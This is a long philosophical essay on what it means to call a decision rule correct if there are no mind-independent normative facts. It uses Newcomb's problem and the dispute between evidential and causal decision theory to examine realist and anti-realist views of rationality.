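# What "Correct" Means for a Decision Rule if There Are No Mind-Independent Normative Facts

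## What is being claimed when a decision rule is called correct?

Decision theory studies how agents choose, or ought to choose, when they cannot be sure what their choices will lead to. Philosophers have argued for decades over which of several rival decision rules is correct. They often agree about what each choice would lead to, and with what probability, but seem to disagree about what the agent *ought* to do. This raises a question in metaethics, which asks what claims about right, wrong and "ought" mean, and what (if anything) makes them true. Many philosophers doubt that any fact about what anyone ought to do exists independently of minds. If they are right, it is unclear what calling a decision rule "correct" could mean.

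### Decision problems and decision rules

A decision problem consists of an agent's options, the states the world might be in for all she knows, and an outcome for each pairing of an option with a state. Theorists represent her values by assigning each outcome a number, called its utility, and her beliefs by assigning each state a probability. Thoma's *Decision Theory* gives the example of someone deciding whether to live for a year on a boat that is equally likely to be seaworthy or not. A year on the boat has a utility of 200 if it is seaworthy and 20 if it isn't, and staying at home has a utility of 100 either way. An option's expected value is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. Living on the boat has an expected value of 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, compared with 100 for staying at home, so anyone who maximises expected value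 chooses the boat.

A decision rule is a function that takes an agent's options, beliefs and values and returns the option or options it selects. "Maximise expected value" is one such rule. Another is "Take the option whose worst outcome is least bad", which selects staying at home for Thoma's sailor, since 100 is better than 20. A function is neither true nor false, so anyone who calls a rule correct must be adding a claim to it. The claim is roughly that, in every decision problem, an agent chooses as she ought to, given her beliefs and values, if and only if she takes an option that the rule selects. This is a normative claim, meaning a claim about what someone ought, or has reason, to do or believe.

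### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard test case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces an open box that holds $1,000 and a closed box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the closed box alone or take both. Yesterday a predictor forecast her choice. It put the million in the closed box if it expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected her to take both. The predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever way people choose. The agent knows all of this. Suppose she wants only money and values every dollar equally.

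| | Million in the closed box | Closed box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule that selects the option with the highest expected value conditional on its being chosen. If she takes one box, the predictor has very probably foreseen it, so the million is there with probability 0.99. If she takes both, it is there only if the predictor slipped up, with probability 0.01. The two options therefore come to:

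- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

EDT selects one box by a margin of $979,000.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that selects the option whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Her choice today has no effect on what the predictor did yesterday, so the probability *p* that the million is there must be the same in both rows. Taking one box is worth *p* × $1,000,000. Taking both is worth *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000, which simplifies to *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is therefore worth $1,000 more whatever *p* is, so CDT selects both boxes.

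The principle that an option is better if it is better in every state does not hold for every choice, and CDT does not simply assume it, though it may seem to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that he will either pass his exam or fail it, that studying is wasted effort in both cases, and that he should therefore not study. He overlooks that studying makes passing more likely. EDT and CDT both take account of this, and both select studying if passing matters enough to him. The two rules differ only where an act is evidence for a state that it does nothing to bring about.

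With these payoffs, EDT selects one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%, so the exact figure of 99% matters little. A more serious qualification comes from the philosopher Ellery Eells, who argued that an agent who knows her own beliefs and desires already has whatever evidence her choice could give her about the prediction. The probability of the million is then the same in both rows, and EDT selects both boxes too. Critics reply that an agent may not know how her beliefs and desires produce her choice. The figures above are for an agent who doesn't know enough about herself for Eells's argument to apply.

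### What the two sides agree on

Defenders of the rival rules accept the same table. They agree that the million is there for 99% of the people who take one box and for 1% of those who take both, and that nothing anyone does now can change the contents. They even make the same forecast about each other's winnings. Answering readers' letters in Gardner's 1974 *Scientific American* column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, Nozick stressed that someone who argues for both boxes believes he will end up with only $1,000 and still thinks it best to take both.

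Several readers tried to find a hidden disagreement about facts or tastes. The political scientist William Riker suggested that the two camps merely value money differently. Nozick replied that people who choose differently here may make all the same choices among ordinary gambles, which are the choices one would use to measure how they value money. Stephen Weiss proposed that taking one box maximises expectation while taking both maximises "correct decision". Nozick pointed out that this doesn't explain why the correct decision isn't the one that maximises expectation.

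Evidential and causal decision theorists compute different quantities under the name "expected value", and neither side disputes the other's arithmetic. Giving the quantities separate names did not end the disagreement. In 1978, Allan Gibbard and William Harper called the evidential quantity "value" and the causal one "utility", then argued that the causal quantity is the genuine expected utility. Evidentialists continued to disagree, and people still wanted to know which quantity to choose by.

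The arguments on each side support this. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets out the usual ones. The argument for taking one box is that the agent's only goal is money, and nearly everyone who took one box left with a million, while nearly everyone who took both left with a thousand. In the argument for taking both, a friend has seen inside the closed box and will signal which choice is better for you. She will signal "both" whether the box is empty or full, so you know her advice without looking at her. Defenders of CDT compare the rich one-boxers to people who fly business class, who are richer than the people in economy but didn't get rich by buying the ticket.

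Nozick leaned towards taking both boxes, partly because of a case about a gene. A man doesn't know which of two men is his father. One of them carried a gene that causes both an early, painful death and a taste for scholarship. The son would somewhat prefer to be an academic, but he chooses baseball because that choice would be evidence that he lacks the gene. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", because it was settled long ago which man was his father. He also warned that a clear case doesn't automatically settle an unclear one that resembles it, because whatever makes the second case unclear might also change the answer. Horwich, in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, similarly denies that intuitions about familiar decisions can settle the matter.

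Neither side in these exchanges produces a payoff or a probability that the other had missed. They appeal to facts that both accept, but disagree about which of those facts should determine the choice. Nozick reported in 1969 that people divide almost evenly, a remark that Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) repeats. Of the first 148 letters to *Scientific American*, however, 89 favored taking one box and 37 favored taking both. After more than fifty years of professional debate, Schwarz sees no consensus coming. Garfinkel, in *Realism and Rationality* (2019), takes the dispute to be over a separate normative question, one that has an answer only if normative realism is true.

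### Criterion, procedure and description

Someone who asks which decision rule is correct might be asking for a criterion of rightness, which states what makes a choice the one the agent ought to make. They might instead be asking for a decision procedure, which is a method the agent should follow when deciding. Or they might want a description of how people in fact choose.

MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, uses chess to explain the difference between a criterion and a procedure. Checkmate is the criterion for winning, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will lose to one who follows simpler advice, such as keeping the queen back early on. Moral philosophers needed the distinction because critics of utilitarianism objected that nobody can add up all the consequences of an act before acting. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, answered that such critics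 confuse an account of what makes acts right with a procedure for making decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consequentialism gives a financial example, in which total return is the criterion of a good investment but the best procedure may be to buy an index fund and stop thinking about it.

This distinction matters for Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent hears about the game a day early, before the predictor has studied her, and can take a pill that will make her a reliable one-boxer. Taking the pill *causes* the predictor to expect one box. Under CDT, the pill has an expected value of about $990,000, compared with about $11,000 for staying a two-boxer, so CDT recommends the pill. The next day, when the boxes are in front of her, CDT still ranks taking both $1,000 higher, though the pill will make her take one. Taking the pill and taking one box are different acts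 with different effects, so a causal decision theorist can consistently hold that it is rational to become a one-boxer and irrational to one-box. The claim that agents who follow a certain procedure end up richer is therefore different from the claim that a certain criterion is true, and inferring one from the other requires an argument.

A decision rule may also be meant to describe how people choose, rather than how they ought to choose. *Decision Theory and Rationality* (Buchak 2009), a review of a book by José Luis Bermúdez, discusses a well-known experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which a disease threatens 600 people. Most people prefer a programme that saves 200 for certain to one with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saving nobody. But when the first programme is described as one in which 400 will die for certain, and the second as one with a one-in-three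 chance that nobody dies and otherwise all 600 do, most people choose the gamble. The choices are the same and only the wording has changed. A theory meant to predict behaviour has to treat the two wordings as different options, while a theory of what people ought to choose, on the face of it, should not.

In *The End of Decision Theory*, Weatherson holds that decision theory describes how a certain idealised decider does choose, not how anyone ought to choose, and that it is useful because it helps explain real behaviour. On that view, a correct theory would presumably be one that explains well. That is a reasonable use of "correct", but it doesn't capture what one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about, since both are trying to work out which boxes to take.

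A description is correct if it fits the behaviour it describes, and a procedure is correct for a purpose if it serves that purpose. It is less clear what "correct" means for a criterion of rightness, because we have not yet said what a criterion would have to fit or whose purpose it would have to serve.

### Mind-independence

One answer is that a correct criterion has to fit the normative facts, and that these facts are mind-independent, meaning that they hold whatever anyone thinks, wants, values or would accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* illustrates mind-independence with a diamond. The diamond consists of carbon whatever we think, and we could all be wrong about that, but its value of $1,000 depends on us, because if everyone thought it worth more, it would be worth more. A thing can also depend on minds for its origin even though facts about it don't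 depend on opinion. No car would exist if creatures with minds hadn't designed and built it, yet a car in a locked garage goes on existing whatever anyone thinks, and its weight and mileage don't depend on opinion either. The claim about normative facts concerns this independence from opinion rather than independence of origin.

All the rules above take the agent's beliefs and values as inputs, so what she ought to choose depends on her mind. If she didn't care about money, neither EDT nor CDT would give her much reason to pursue a million dollars. A realist can accept this and still hold that the *link* between inputs and choice is mind-independent. On this view, anyone with a particular set of beliefs and values ought to take one box (or both), even if she and everybody else would reject the rule on reflection.

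### Five positions

Non-natural realists such as Derek Parfit and David Enoch believe that there are mind-independent normative facts that the sciences do not describe. If they are right, "CDT is correct" may be literally true, and the whole profession could be mistaken about it. This position takes the dispute at face value, but its defenders have to explain what such facts are and how anyone could know them.

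Naturalists also believe in normative facts, but they think these are ordinary facts of the kind science can study. For example, a utilitarian naturalist holds that an act's being obligatory is the same thing as its producing the most happiness. Similarly, a naturalist might say that the correct decision rule is, by definition, the one whose followers do best by some measure. These facts may or may not depend on minds, depending on which ones the naturalist chooses. A naturalist who thinks goodness is whatever a person approves of, for instance, makes goodness depend on minds.

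According to error theory, normative claims are meant to state facts, but no such facts exist. The usual comparison is with atheism, according to which believers mean what they say about God, but God does not exist. An error theorist about decision rules holds that neither "CDT is correct" nor "EDT is correct" is true, because there are no normative facts for either claim to state.

Expressivists think it is a mistake to look for a fact that makes a decision rule correct. A. J. Ayer held in 1936 that "Stealing money is wrong" states nothing true or false and is more like saying "Stealing money!!" in a tone of disapproval. Applied to decision theory, the view is that someone who calls CDT correct expresses an attitude or a plan, perhaps a plan to take both boxes if they ever face Newcomb's problem. The long-standing difficulty is that normative sentences behave grammatically like ordinary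 descriptions. For example, one can say "if CDT is correct, she should take both" without favouring CDT.

According to constructivism about reasons, a claim about what an agent has reason to do is true when it follows from her practical standpoint, which is the whole set of her values, plans and judgements about reasons. If her standpoint commits her to caring only about what her acts bring about, CDT may be correct for her, while a different rule might be correct for someone with a different standpoint.

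Philosophers developed most of these positions for morality, and a view about morality needn't carry over to rational choice. In two of the possibilities Wei Dai lists in *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, there are no facts about what everyone should value. One still includes facts about rationality, while the other has no normative facts of either sort, so nothing settles which decision theory is right. A person can therefore be an anti-realist about whether theft is wrong and still be a realist about which choice is rational in Newcomb's problem.

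Philosophers disagree about whether constructivism counts as realism. The encyclopedia's entry on moral anti-realism classifies such views as anti-realist, because the facts they allow depend on us. It also mentions Gideon Rosen's distinction between minimal realism, which requires only that expressivism and error theory be false, and robust realism, which also requires objectivity. Constructivism is realist only in the minimal sense. Garfinkel is stricter, and counts even naturalists as anti-realists about the distinctively normative properties that Parfit and Enoch have in mind. In what follows, "normative realism" means the view that some normative claims are true because of mind-independent facts. By this definition, constructivism is not a form of realism, but naturalism is whenever the natural facts it appeals to are mind-independent. Rejecting realism in this sense does not by itself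 commit anyone to denying that a decision rule can be correct.

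## Why think that correctness requires mind-independent facts?

Realists often hold that if there are no mind-independent normative facts, there is nothing for a decision rule to be correct about.

Garfinkel's *Realism and Rationality* makes this argument against the "rationality community", a loose group of people who discuss reasoning on sites such as LessWrong. Many of them call themselves anti-realists, yet some argue at length that CDT and EDT are both wrong and that a newer rule, functional decision theory, is correct. Garfinkel replies that if there are no facts about what anyone should do, no decision theory is correct. An anti-realist who joins the debate is like an atheist who eagerly follows arguments about which god is the true one.

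Garfinkel finds the same tension in someone who is 60% confident in CDT and 40% confident in EDT. This person seems to be unsure about some fact, but according to anti-realism there is no such fact. Anti-realism also doesn't imply that we should just do what we want, though some people infer this from the claim that there are no "shoulds". If nothing is true about what we should do, then "we should do what we want" is no truer than "we should all open souvenir shops". "Choose whatever best satisfies your preferences" is itself a claim about what to do, so an anti-realist can't treat it as what remains after rejecting all normative claims.

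A realist has to show that we can't do without claims about what we should do, and that only mind-independent facts could make them true. Showing that one group is inconsistent isn't enough, since its members could become consistent by dropping the debate.

### What deliberation presupposes

David Enoch, whom Garfinkel quotes, describes a law student who has lost her enthusiasm for law and still dreams of studying philosophy. She asks how happy each career would make her, how good she would be at it, what it pays, and whether her father's disappointment should count. She could answer nearly all of these questions and still wonder what it makes most sense to do. Although the decision is hers, it feels to her as though the answer isn't up to her, and she seems to be trying to discover it.

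Newcomb's problem is an unusually clear example of a question that remains when there is nothing empirical left to investigate. The agent knows the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and that nothing she does will change what is in the boxes, but she still wonders which boxes to take.

Enoch builds an argument for realism on this experience, which he sketched in *An Outline of an Argument for Robust Metanormative Realism*. His model is a familiar argument about unobservable things. We may believe in electrons, which nobody can see, because our best explanations need them. Enoch thinks that we need normative truths too, though for deliberating rather than for explaining. Kelley, in *Zetetic Indispensability and Epistemic Justification*, sets out the argument premise by premise. In simplified form, it runs:

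1. If a project is one we can't rationally opt out of, and a way of forming beliefs is indispensable to it, then we are justified in relying on that way of forming beliefs.
2. Deliberating about what to do is such a project.
3. Deliberation would lose its point unless we believed in normative truths that don't depend on us.
4. So we have some justification for believing in such truths.

Tristram McPherson and David Plunkett reject premise 1. They argue that the justification for a belief should be connected to whether the belief is true, and that needing a belief for a project, even an unavoidable one, doesn't make the belief more likely to be true. Kelley finds this compelling, so she restricts the premise to projects that are part of being a successful inquirer. She argues that deliberation qualifies because creatures like us have to decide how to find things out. For example, someone who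 wants to know where to buy a certain mushroom has to decide whether to try the farmers' market and how to get there. This restriction connects the argument to truth, but the argument still needs premise 3.

Lenman (2014), in *Deliberation, Schmeliberation*, attacks that premise. He imagines an activity called "schmeliberation", in which people think hard about what to do, judge the results by their own deeply held concerns, and take no interest in mind-independent normative truths. Schmeliberation can go well or badly, and it doesn't feel like picking one of several identical cereal boxes. Lenman claims that it feels exactly like deliberation, so we can't tell from the feeling which of the two we are doing. He adds that if Enoch stopped believing in such truths tomorrow, Enoch would still care about his family and his own happiness, and would go on making plans.

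I think Lenman is right about the feeling, but his reply leaves a difficulty for decision theory. In schmeliberation, the standard has to come from the agent's own concerns. The agent in Newcomb's problem wants only money, and one-boxers and two-boxers both claim to serve that desire. Wanting money doesn't obviously settle whether she should choose the act with the best effects or the act that is the best evidence that she will be rich. Unless something else in her outlook settles this, Lenman's standard doesn't determine which rule is correct when the two disagree.

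### Could "should" refer to a natural fact?

A naturalist would say that there is an answer to discover and that it is an ordinary fact. The classic objection is G. E. Moore's "open question" argument, from *Principia Ethica* (1903). Moore directed it at definitions of "good", and Garfinkel applies it to "should". Whatever natural fact the law student knows about an option, for instance that it would make her happiest or that she would settle on it after long reflection, she could still sensibly ask, "Given all this, what should I do?" If "should" meant "would make me happiest", the question would be as silly as asking whether a bachelor is married.

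Derek Parfit's "triviality objection" concerns what happens to disagreements. Garfinkel illustrates it with a man at the end of his life who cares only about pleasure and pain. The devil, say, offers him a year of certain torture in return for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a prize, which consists of a trillion years of equally intense bliss plus one lollipop. Count the year of torture as −1, each year of bliss as +1, and the lollipop as some tiny positive amount *l*. The expected value of accepting is:

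−1 + (1/10¹²) × (10¹² + *l*) = *l*/10¹²

The bliss exactly offsets the torture in expectation, so the lollipop makes accepting very slightly better than refusing, which is worth 0. A theorist who believes in maximising expected value says the agent should accept, while one who believes in avoiding risk says he should refuse, because he is almost certain to be tortured for a year and get nothing for it.

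Suppose that "he should accept" means "accepting maximises the expected fulfilment of his desires". Then the first theorist has stated only the tautology that the option with the highest expected fulfilment has the highest expected fulfilment, and the second has contradicted herself by denying it. Neither description fits, because both understand the arithmetic and still disagree about something. Defining "should" as "what someone who wins would do" is too vague to help, because the gamble wins in one case and loses in all the others. If we sharpen it to "what maximises expected winning", the tautology returns. The same problem arises for CDT and EDT. If "should" means "has the best expected effects", the two-boxer's position is trivial and the one-boxer's is absurd.

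This is a strong objection to any definition that builds in one side's theory, but a weaker one to definitions that don't. Suppose that "he should accept" means "he would accept after full and informed reflection". Then both theorists are making a substantive claim about the man, and one of them may be wrong. The realist has to fall back on Moore's argument that the man could know what he would decide after reflection and still wonder whether to do it. But people can sensibly wonder whether two things are the same even when they are, as they once did about water and H₂O. Moore's argument shows at most that "should" differs in meaning from any natural description, not that the two pick out different facts.

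### Can anyone have reason to be an anti-realist?

Another argument concerns belief rather than action. If there are no normative facts of any kind, there are no facts about what anyone ought to believe, so it can't be true that we ought to believe anti-realism. Garfinkel takes the point from Parfit's *On What Matters*, which says that if we had decisive reasons to believe there are no normative truths, that would itself have to be a normative truth.

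Parfit admits that this may not refute the sceptic. If there are no normative facts, then "there are no normative facts" is true, whether or not anyone ought to believe it. The anti-realist can still say that realists believe something false, but she can't say that they are violating a mind-independent requirement on belief.

Lukas Gloor, who has defended anti-realism at length, replies that an anti-realist's belief in her own view can still meet the standards she reasons by, such as consistency with her other beliefs and with what she observes. The belief is self-defeating only if "justified" means what realists take it to mean, which is part of what the two sides disagree about. The charge also doesn't apply to anyone who accepts facts about what to believe but rejects facts about what to do. But having accepted one kind of irreducible normative fact, she can't dismiss the other kind merely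 for being strange.

### What the facts would be like

Garfinkel is sympathetic to realism but does not call himself a realist. He finds realism suspicious as an account both of what exists and of what we could know.

On the non-naturalist version, the fact that an agent ought to take both boxes is not physical or psychological and has no effects. So if CDT is correct in this sense, its correctness has never influenced any philosopher's opinion of it. Lenman points out how odd this makes the idea that reasons guide us. A signpost guides a walker because she sees it, but normative truths that cause nothing can't guide anyone that way. Our beliefs about them guide us instead, and the truths did nothing to produce those beliefs.

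That raises the question of why anyone's opinions about such facts should be reliable. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, gives the best-known version of this problem. She starts from the claim that natural selection has greatly influenced what humans value. Nearly everyone thinks they have reason to help their children survive and to return favours. Ancestors with the opposite tendencies would have left few descendants. On her account, selection shaped the basic tendencies we inherited, which are like those we see in chimpanzees, rather than the judgements themselves. These tendencies then shaped our judgements, along with culture and reflection. Street asks realists how this history relates to the mind-independent truths they believe in.

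Suppose realists say that the selective pressures on our values have no relation to the normative truths. Then forming our values under selection was like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We could have reached the truth only by extraordinary luck, given how many other values are possible. A realist may answer that we have since corrected our values by reasoning. Street replies that we test evaluative judgements against other evaluative judgements, and if selection distorted all of them, the ones we use as tests are no better than the ones we are testing.

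Parfit suggested, roughly, that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise normative truths, and he compared our ability to respond to reasons with the cheetah's speed. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and compares it with a rival, on which valuing one's children helped our ancestors to reproduce simply because people who valued their children looked after them. The rival is simpler because it doesn't involve normative truths. It is also clearer, because nobody has explained how failing to notice an irreducible normative truth would harm a creature in the way that failing to notice a predator does. And it explains more. Humans tend to favour their own group over outsiders, a tendency that many of us reject on reflection. The rival can explain why we have this tendency, but the hypothesis that we evolved to recognise normative truths can't.

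Naturalists seem better able to answer this problem, because natural facts have effects, but Street argues that they still face it. If our attitudes determine which natural facts are normative, the view is no longer realist. If they don't, naturalists have to explain why our evolved opinions about which natural facts are normative should be right. A naturalist who says that the correct decision rule is the one that does best by some measure has to explain why we should be right about the measure.

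### Did selection favour the correct decision rule?

Judgements about decision rules might seem to be an exception, because good choices help keep us alive, while it is hard to see why grasping moral truths would. An animal that ignored the likely effects of its actions would soon die.

However, the cliff and the fall are enough to explain the animal's death. Animals that respond to the likely effects of their actions survive because of those effects, and they would survive just as well if there were no fact about how they ought to choose. So Street's simpler hypothesis has the same advantage here as it has in ethics. Most decision theorists also reject some of our evolved tendencies in choosing, which are in this way like the tendency to favour one's own group. For example, Tversky and Kahneman's subjects changed their choice between the same two programmes when the wording changed.

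Selection is also a poor guide in the cases where the rules disagree. Suppose that animals meet in pairs, and each either shares food or grabs it. Two sharers leave 3 offspring each and two grabbers leave 1 each. When a grabber meets a sharer, the grabber leaves 5 and the sharer none. Whatever its partner does, an animal does better by grabbing, and if animals pair at random then grabbers take over. But animals often live near their relatives, so like may tend to meet like. If 90% of sharers' partners are sharers, and only 10% of grabbers' partners are, then on average:

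- A sharer leaves 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7 offspring
- A grabber leaves 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 offspring

Sharing spreads even though no animal's sharing causes its partner to share. The calculation has the same form as EDT's because it weights each outcome by its probability given the act. Skyrms therefore holds, in *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision*, that the right framework for evolution with correlated encounters is the one in Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision*, the classic statement of EDT.

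Selection can favour acts that CDT rejects, which is awkward for a causal decision theorist who hopes that selection tracked the correct rule. But this doesn't support evidential decision theory either, because sharers spread by leaving more offspring, and they would have spread in the same way if CDT were the correct criterion. Selection favours types of animal that do better on average. Whether an agent should choose by that average is a separate question, and it is very close to the original dispute between one-boxers and two-boxers.

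### How realists answer the Darwinian argument

Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, accepts that realists owe an explanation of how we could know normative truths. His answer, as Lenman reports it, is a "pre-established harmony" without God. On this account, selection pushed our beliefs towards survival, or things that promote it, and survival is in fact good. Our beliefs therefore partly match the normative truths, although neither produced the other. Lenman objects that this relies on a lucky coincidence. He also objects that Enoch defends the premise that survival is good by saying it is hard to deny, when evolved creatures would find it hard to deny whether or not it were true.

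Even if we grant Enoch's premise, it helps little with decision theory. It might explain why we are right to care about the likely results of our actions, which CDT and EDT both recommend in ordinary cases. To explain how we could know which rule is right in Newcomb's problem, a realist would need a premise about whether to go by an act's effects or by how people who act that way tend to fare, and that is what CDT and EDT disagree about.

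Other realists defend the options that Street calls hopeless. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues against all the main objections to the idea that our moral attitudes track moral facts. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that if a particular normative claim is true, realists can safely deny that selection and the normative truths are related, and if it is false, they can safely accept a relation. He concludes that Darwin's theory adds nothing to the worries that realists already had.

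A broader reply is that the argument proves too much. Selection also shaped our judgements about what counts as a good reason to believe something, so if the argument defeats realism about reasons for action, it also defeats realism about reasons for belief, which many people find much harder to give up. A 2011 course handout, *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma*, describes this reply as common. Guardo, in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, shows that Street herself relies on claims about what to believe, such as the claim that we should choose between scientific hypotheses by their simplicity, clarity and explanatory power. I don't think this rescues the realist, because Street can borrow these premises from her opponents, and Guardo thinks that actual realists accept them.

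The argument is only against our knowledge of mind-independent normative facts, as both Guardo and Garfinkel notice. Such facts might still exist, so one of the two decision rules might be correct even though nobody can tell which. But this would do little to help anyone who turned to realism to make sense of the debate. If it is odd for an atheist to follow arguments about which god is the true one, it is nearly as odd for a believer to follow them while convinced that no argument could bear on the answer.

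### Realism about rationality alone

In the discussion that followed Garfinkel's post, Wei Dai objected that few people reject every kind of normative fact. More often, they are realists about rationality and anti-realists about morality. His *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* sets out the range of positions:

1. There are facts about what everyone should value, and most intelligent beings discover them and come to share similar preferences.
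2. There are such facts, and most intelligent beings have some part of their mind that responds to them, but that part isn't fully in control.
3. There are no facts about what everyone should value, but there are facts about how to turn emotions, drives and vague intuitions into consistent preferences.
4. There are no facts of that kind either, but each person's reflection on what they want converges on a stable answer.
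5. Reflection doesn't converge, and may depend on whether you drank a cup of coffee first. There are still facts about what is rational.
6. There are no normative facts at all, including facts about what is rational.

Only the last one rules out any fact about which decision theory is right, so the comparison with the atheist doesn't apply to everyone who rejects moral realism.

Garfinkel answered that nearly all the standard arguments against moral realism work equally well against realism about rationality. A fact that we should satisfy our own preferences is as mysterious as a fact that we should maximise global happiness, and it is equally unclear how we could know either. This seems right about the arguments from strangeness and from evolution. Someone who rejects moral facts because they would be causally inert and unknowable has the same reason to reject irreducible facts about decision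 rules. But people also doubt moral realism because they can't believe that every possible agent ought to have the same goals. That doubt doesn't apply to realism about rationality, since a decision rule takes the agent's goals as given. Whether Wei Dai's middle position is stable therefore depends on why a person gave up moral realism.

Richard Ngo replied in the same discussion that many claims about rationality are only about what best serves a given goal, so they require no irreducible normative facts.

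### Does an irreducible "ought" do any work?

Gloor objects mainly that the idea of irreducible normative facts has too little content to be useful. He invents "super-reasons" and stipulates that they make certain actions the ones we ought to do. We know nothing else about them. For all we know, we have a super-reason to clap our hands three times every Friday. Nobody would care about super-reasons, because nothing connects them to anything we care about.

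Realists usually introduce the idea of irreducible reasons with cases that nobody disputes, such as Parfit's claim that we always have a reason to want to avoid agony. But anti-realists want to avoid agony too. If irreducible reasons supported only what everyone already accepts, believing in them would not change how we reason. To make a difference, they must also support answers in disputed cases, and then the realist must explain what makes the word "reason" pick out one answer rather than another.

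Everyone agrees that an agent who prefers more money should take $1,000 over nothing when her choice isn't evidence of anything else. One-boxers and two-boxers extend this agreement to Newcomb's problem in different ways. A realist who says that one extension matches the normative facts has not yet explained what about our use of "ought" makes it refer to those facts rather than to whatever the other side has in mind.

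Parfit would reject the demand for an explanation. He held that the concept of a reason is too basic to explain in other terms, and that people grasp it by thinking thoughts that use it. Explanations have to stop somewhere, so this isn't unreasonable. But one-boxers and two-boxers both seem to have grasped the concept, and that hasn't helped them agree.

### From "no mind-independent facts" to "no correct rule"

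Garfinkel defines anti-realism as the view that there is nothing we should do or think, and he names its two main strands as error theory and non-cognitivism, which includes expressivism. Anti-realism in this sense directly implies that no decision rule is correct. But constructivists deny only that normative facts are *mind-independent*. To extend his conclusion to them, Garfinkel would need to show that only a mind-independent fact could make a claim about decision rules true.

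None of the arguments for realism shows that correctness requires mind-independent facts, but they do make it harder to be a casual anti-realist. The two theorists who advise the man with the devil's offer agree about his desires, the probabilities and the arithmetic, yet they appear to contradict each other without either talking nonsense. Anyone who rejects realism but still calls decision rules correct has to explain this apparent disagreement. It might be a clash of attitudes or plans, or a question about what follows from the man's own values, or the two might be using "should" in different senses. An error theorist can say that both are wrong, but then she has to stop arguing that either rule is correct, and Garfinkel's comparison with the atheist is entirely fair in her case.

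## Is the correct rule simply the one that does best?

People who want to call decision rules correct without appealing to normative facts often define "correct" as "most successful". We can explain why one way of choosing leaves people richer than another without normative facts.

Richard Ngo made an argument of this kind in the discussion of *Realism and Rationality*. He separated two claims about being a Bayesian, someone who assigns probabilities to beliefs and revises them by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. The first is that, given unlimited computing power, being a Bayesian is the best way to achieve any goal that depends on understanding the world. The second is that you should be a Bayesian whatever your goals. To find out which one a person believes, Ngo suggests asking whether someone whose only goal is to have false beliefs right now should believe true things anyway. A person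 who says no accepts only the first claim, which is about what a method achieves and doesn't imply that anyone ought to use it.

Garfinkel replied that making a "should" claim conditional on a goal doesn't always remove its normative content. Suppose someone argues that Bayesian updating converges on the truth given infinite experience, so if you want to understand the world, you should be a Bayesian. A critic answers that our lives are finite, and that we should use a more cautious rule that makes badly wrong beliefs less likely. This seems to be a sensible disagreement, but it wouldn't be one if the "should" sentence only repeated the mathematical result. Ngo explains that the first speaker assumes that what works with infinite experience also works fairly well for us, and the critic disputes this empirical assumption. He treats disagreements about goals similarly. If Alice says you should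 eat meat if you want protein, and Bob says you shouldn't eat meat however much you want protein, then on Ngo's account Alice is assuming that you have no other goals that count against eating meat, which Bob disputes.

Ngo's replies work where people disagree about facts or goals, but one-boxers and two-boxers agree about both. Garfinkel lists some questions about an agent who is going to take one box. How much will she probably get, given that she takes one? Would she get more if she took both and the contents of the boxes stayed the same? Would she get more if she had been born a two-boxer? Nearly everyone answers a million dollars, yes, and no. Anyone who defines correctness as success has to say which of these comparisons "does best" refers to.

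### What the comparison holds fixed

The blog post *Decision Theory Anti-realism* lists eight things that "this decision theory is better than that one" might mean. To see why they give different answers, suppose that the predictor examines the agent's disposition and reads it correctly 99% of the time. Suppose also that a miracle could make her act against her disposition at the last moment, too late for the predictor to take it into account. Her average winnings then depend on her disposition as well as her act:

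| | Takes one box | Takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Disposed to take one box | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Disposed to take both boxes | $10,000 | $11,000 |

On the post's first reading, a miracle overrides the agent's programming at the moment of choice, and the better theory is the one whose choice then turns out better. This means comparing two figures in the same row, and since taking both boxes yields $1,000 more in each row, this reading favours CDT.

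The second reading compares the actual agents who choose as each theory recommends. Without miracles, people act on their dispositions, so the comparison is between $990,000 and $11,000. This reading favours EDT and, according to the post, is essentially its definition.

Other readings put the miracle earlier, when something determines the agent's make-up. If the miracle happens before the predictor examines her, making her a one-boxer also changes what the predictor does, so one-boxing wins, whereas two-boxing wins if it happens afterwards. The post also distinguishes agents who choose what a theory recommends from agents who reason by it. The two can fare differently if, for instance, a demon fines everyone who reasons by EDT but not those who take one box out of habit.

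Two of the readings are about programmers. The first compares programs by their earnings, and those that take one box earn the most, provided that the predictor examines the finished program. The second compares programmers by the earnings of the programs they write. Here, those who believe CDT may do as well as those who believe EDT, because a programmer who believes CDT can see that writing a one-boxing program will cause the predictor to put in the million. CDT can therefore do badly as a program even if programmers who believe it do well.

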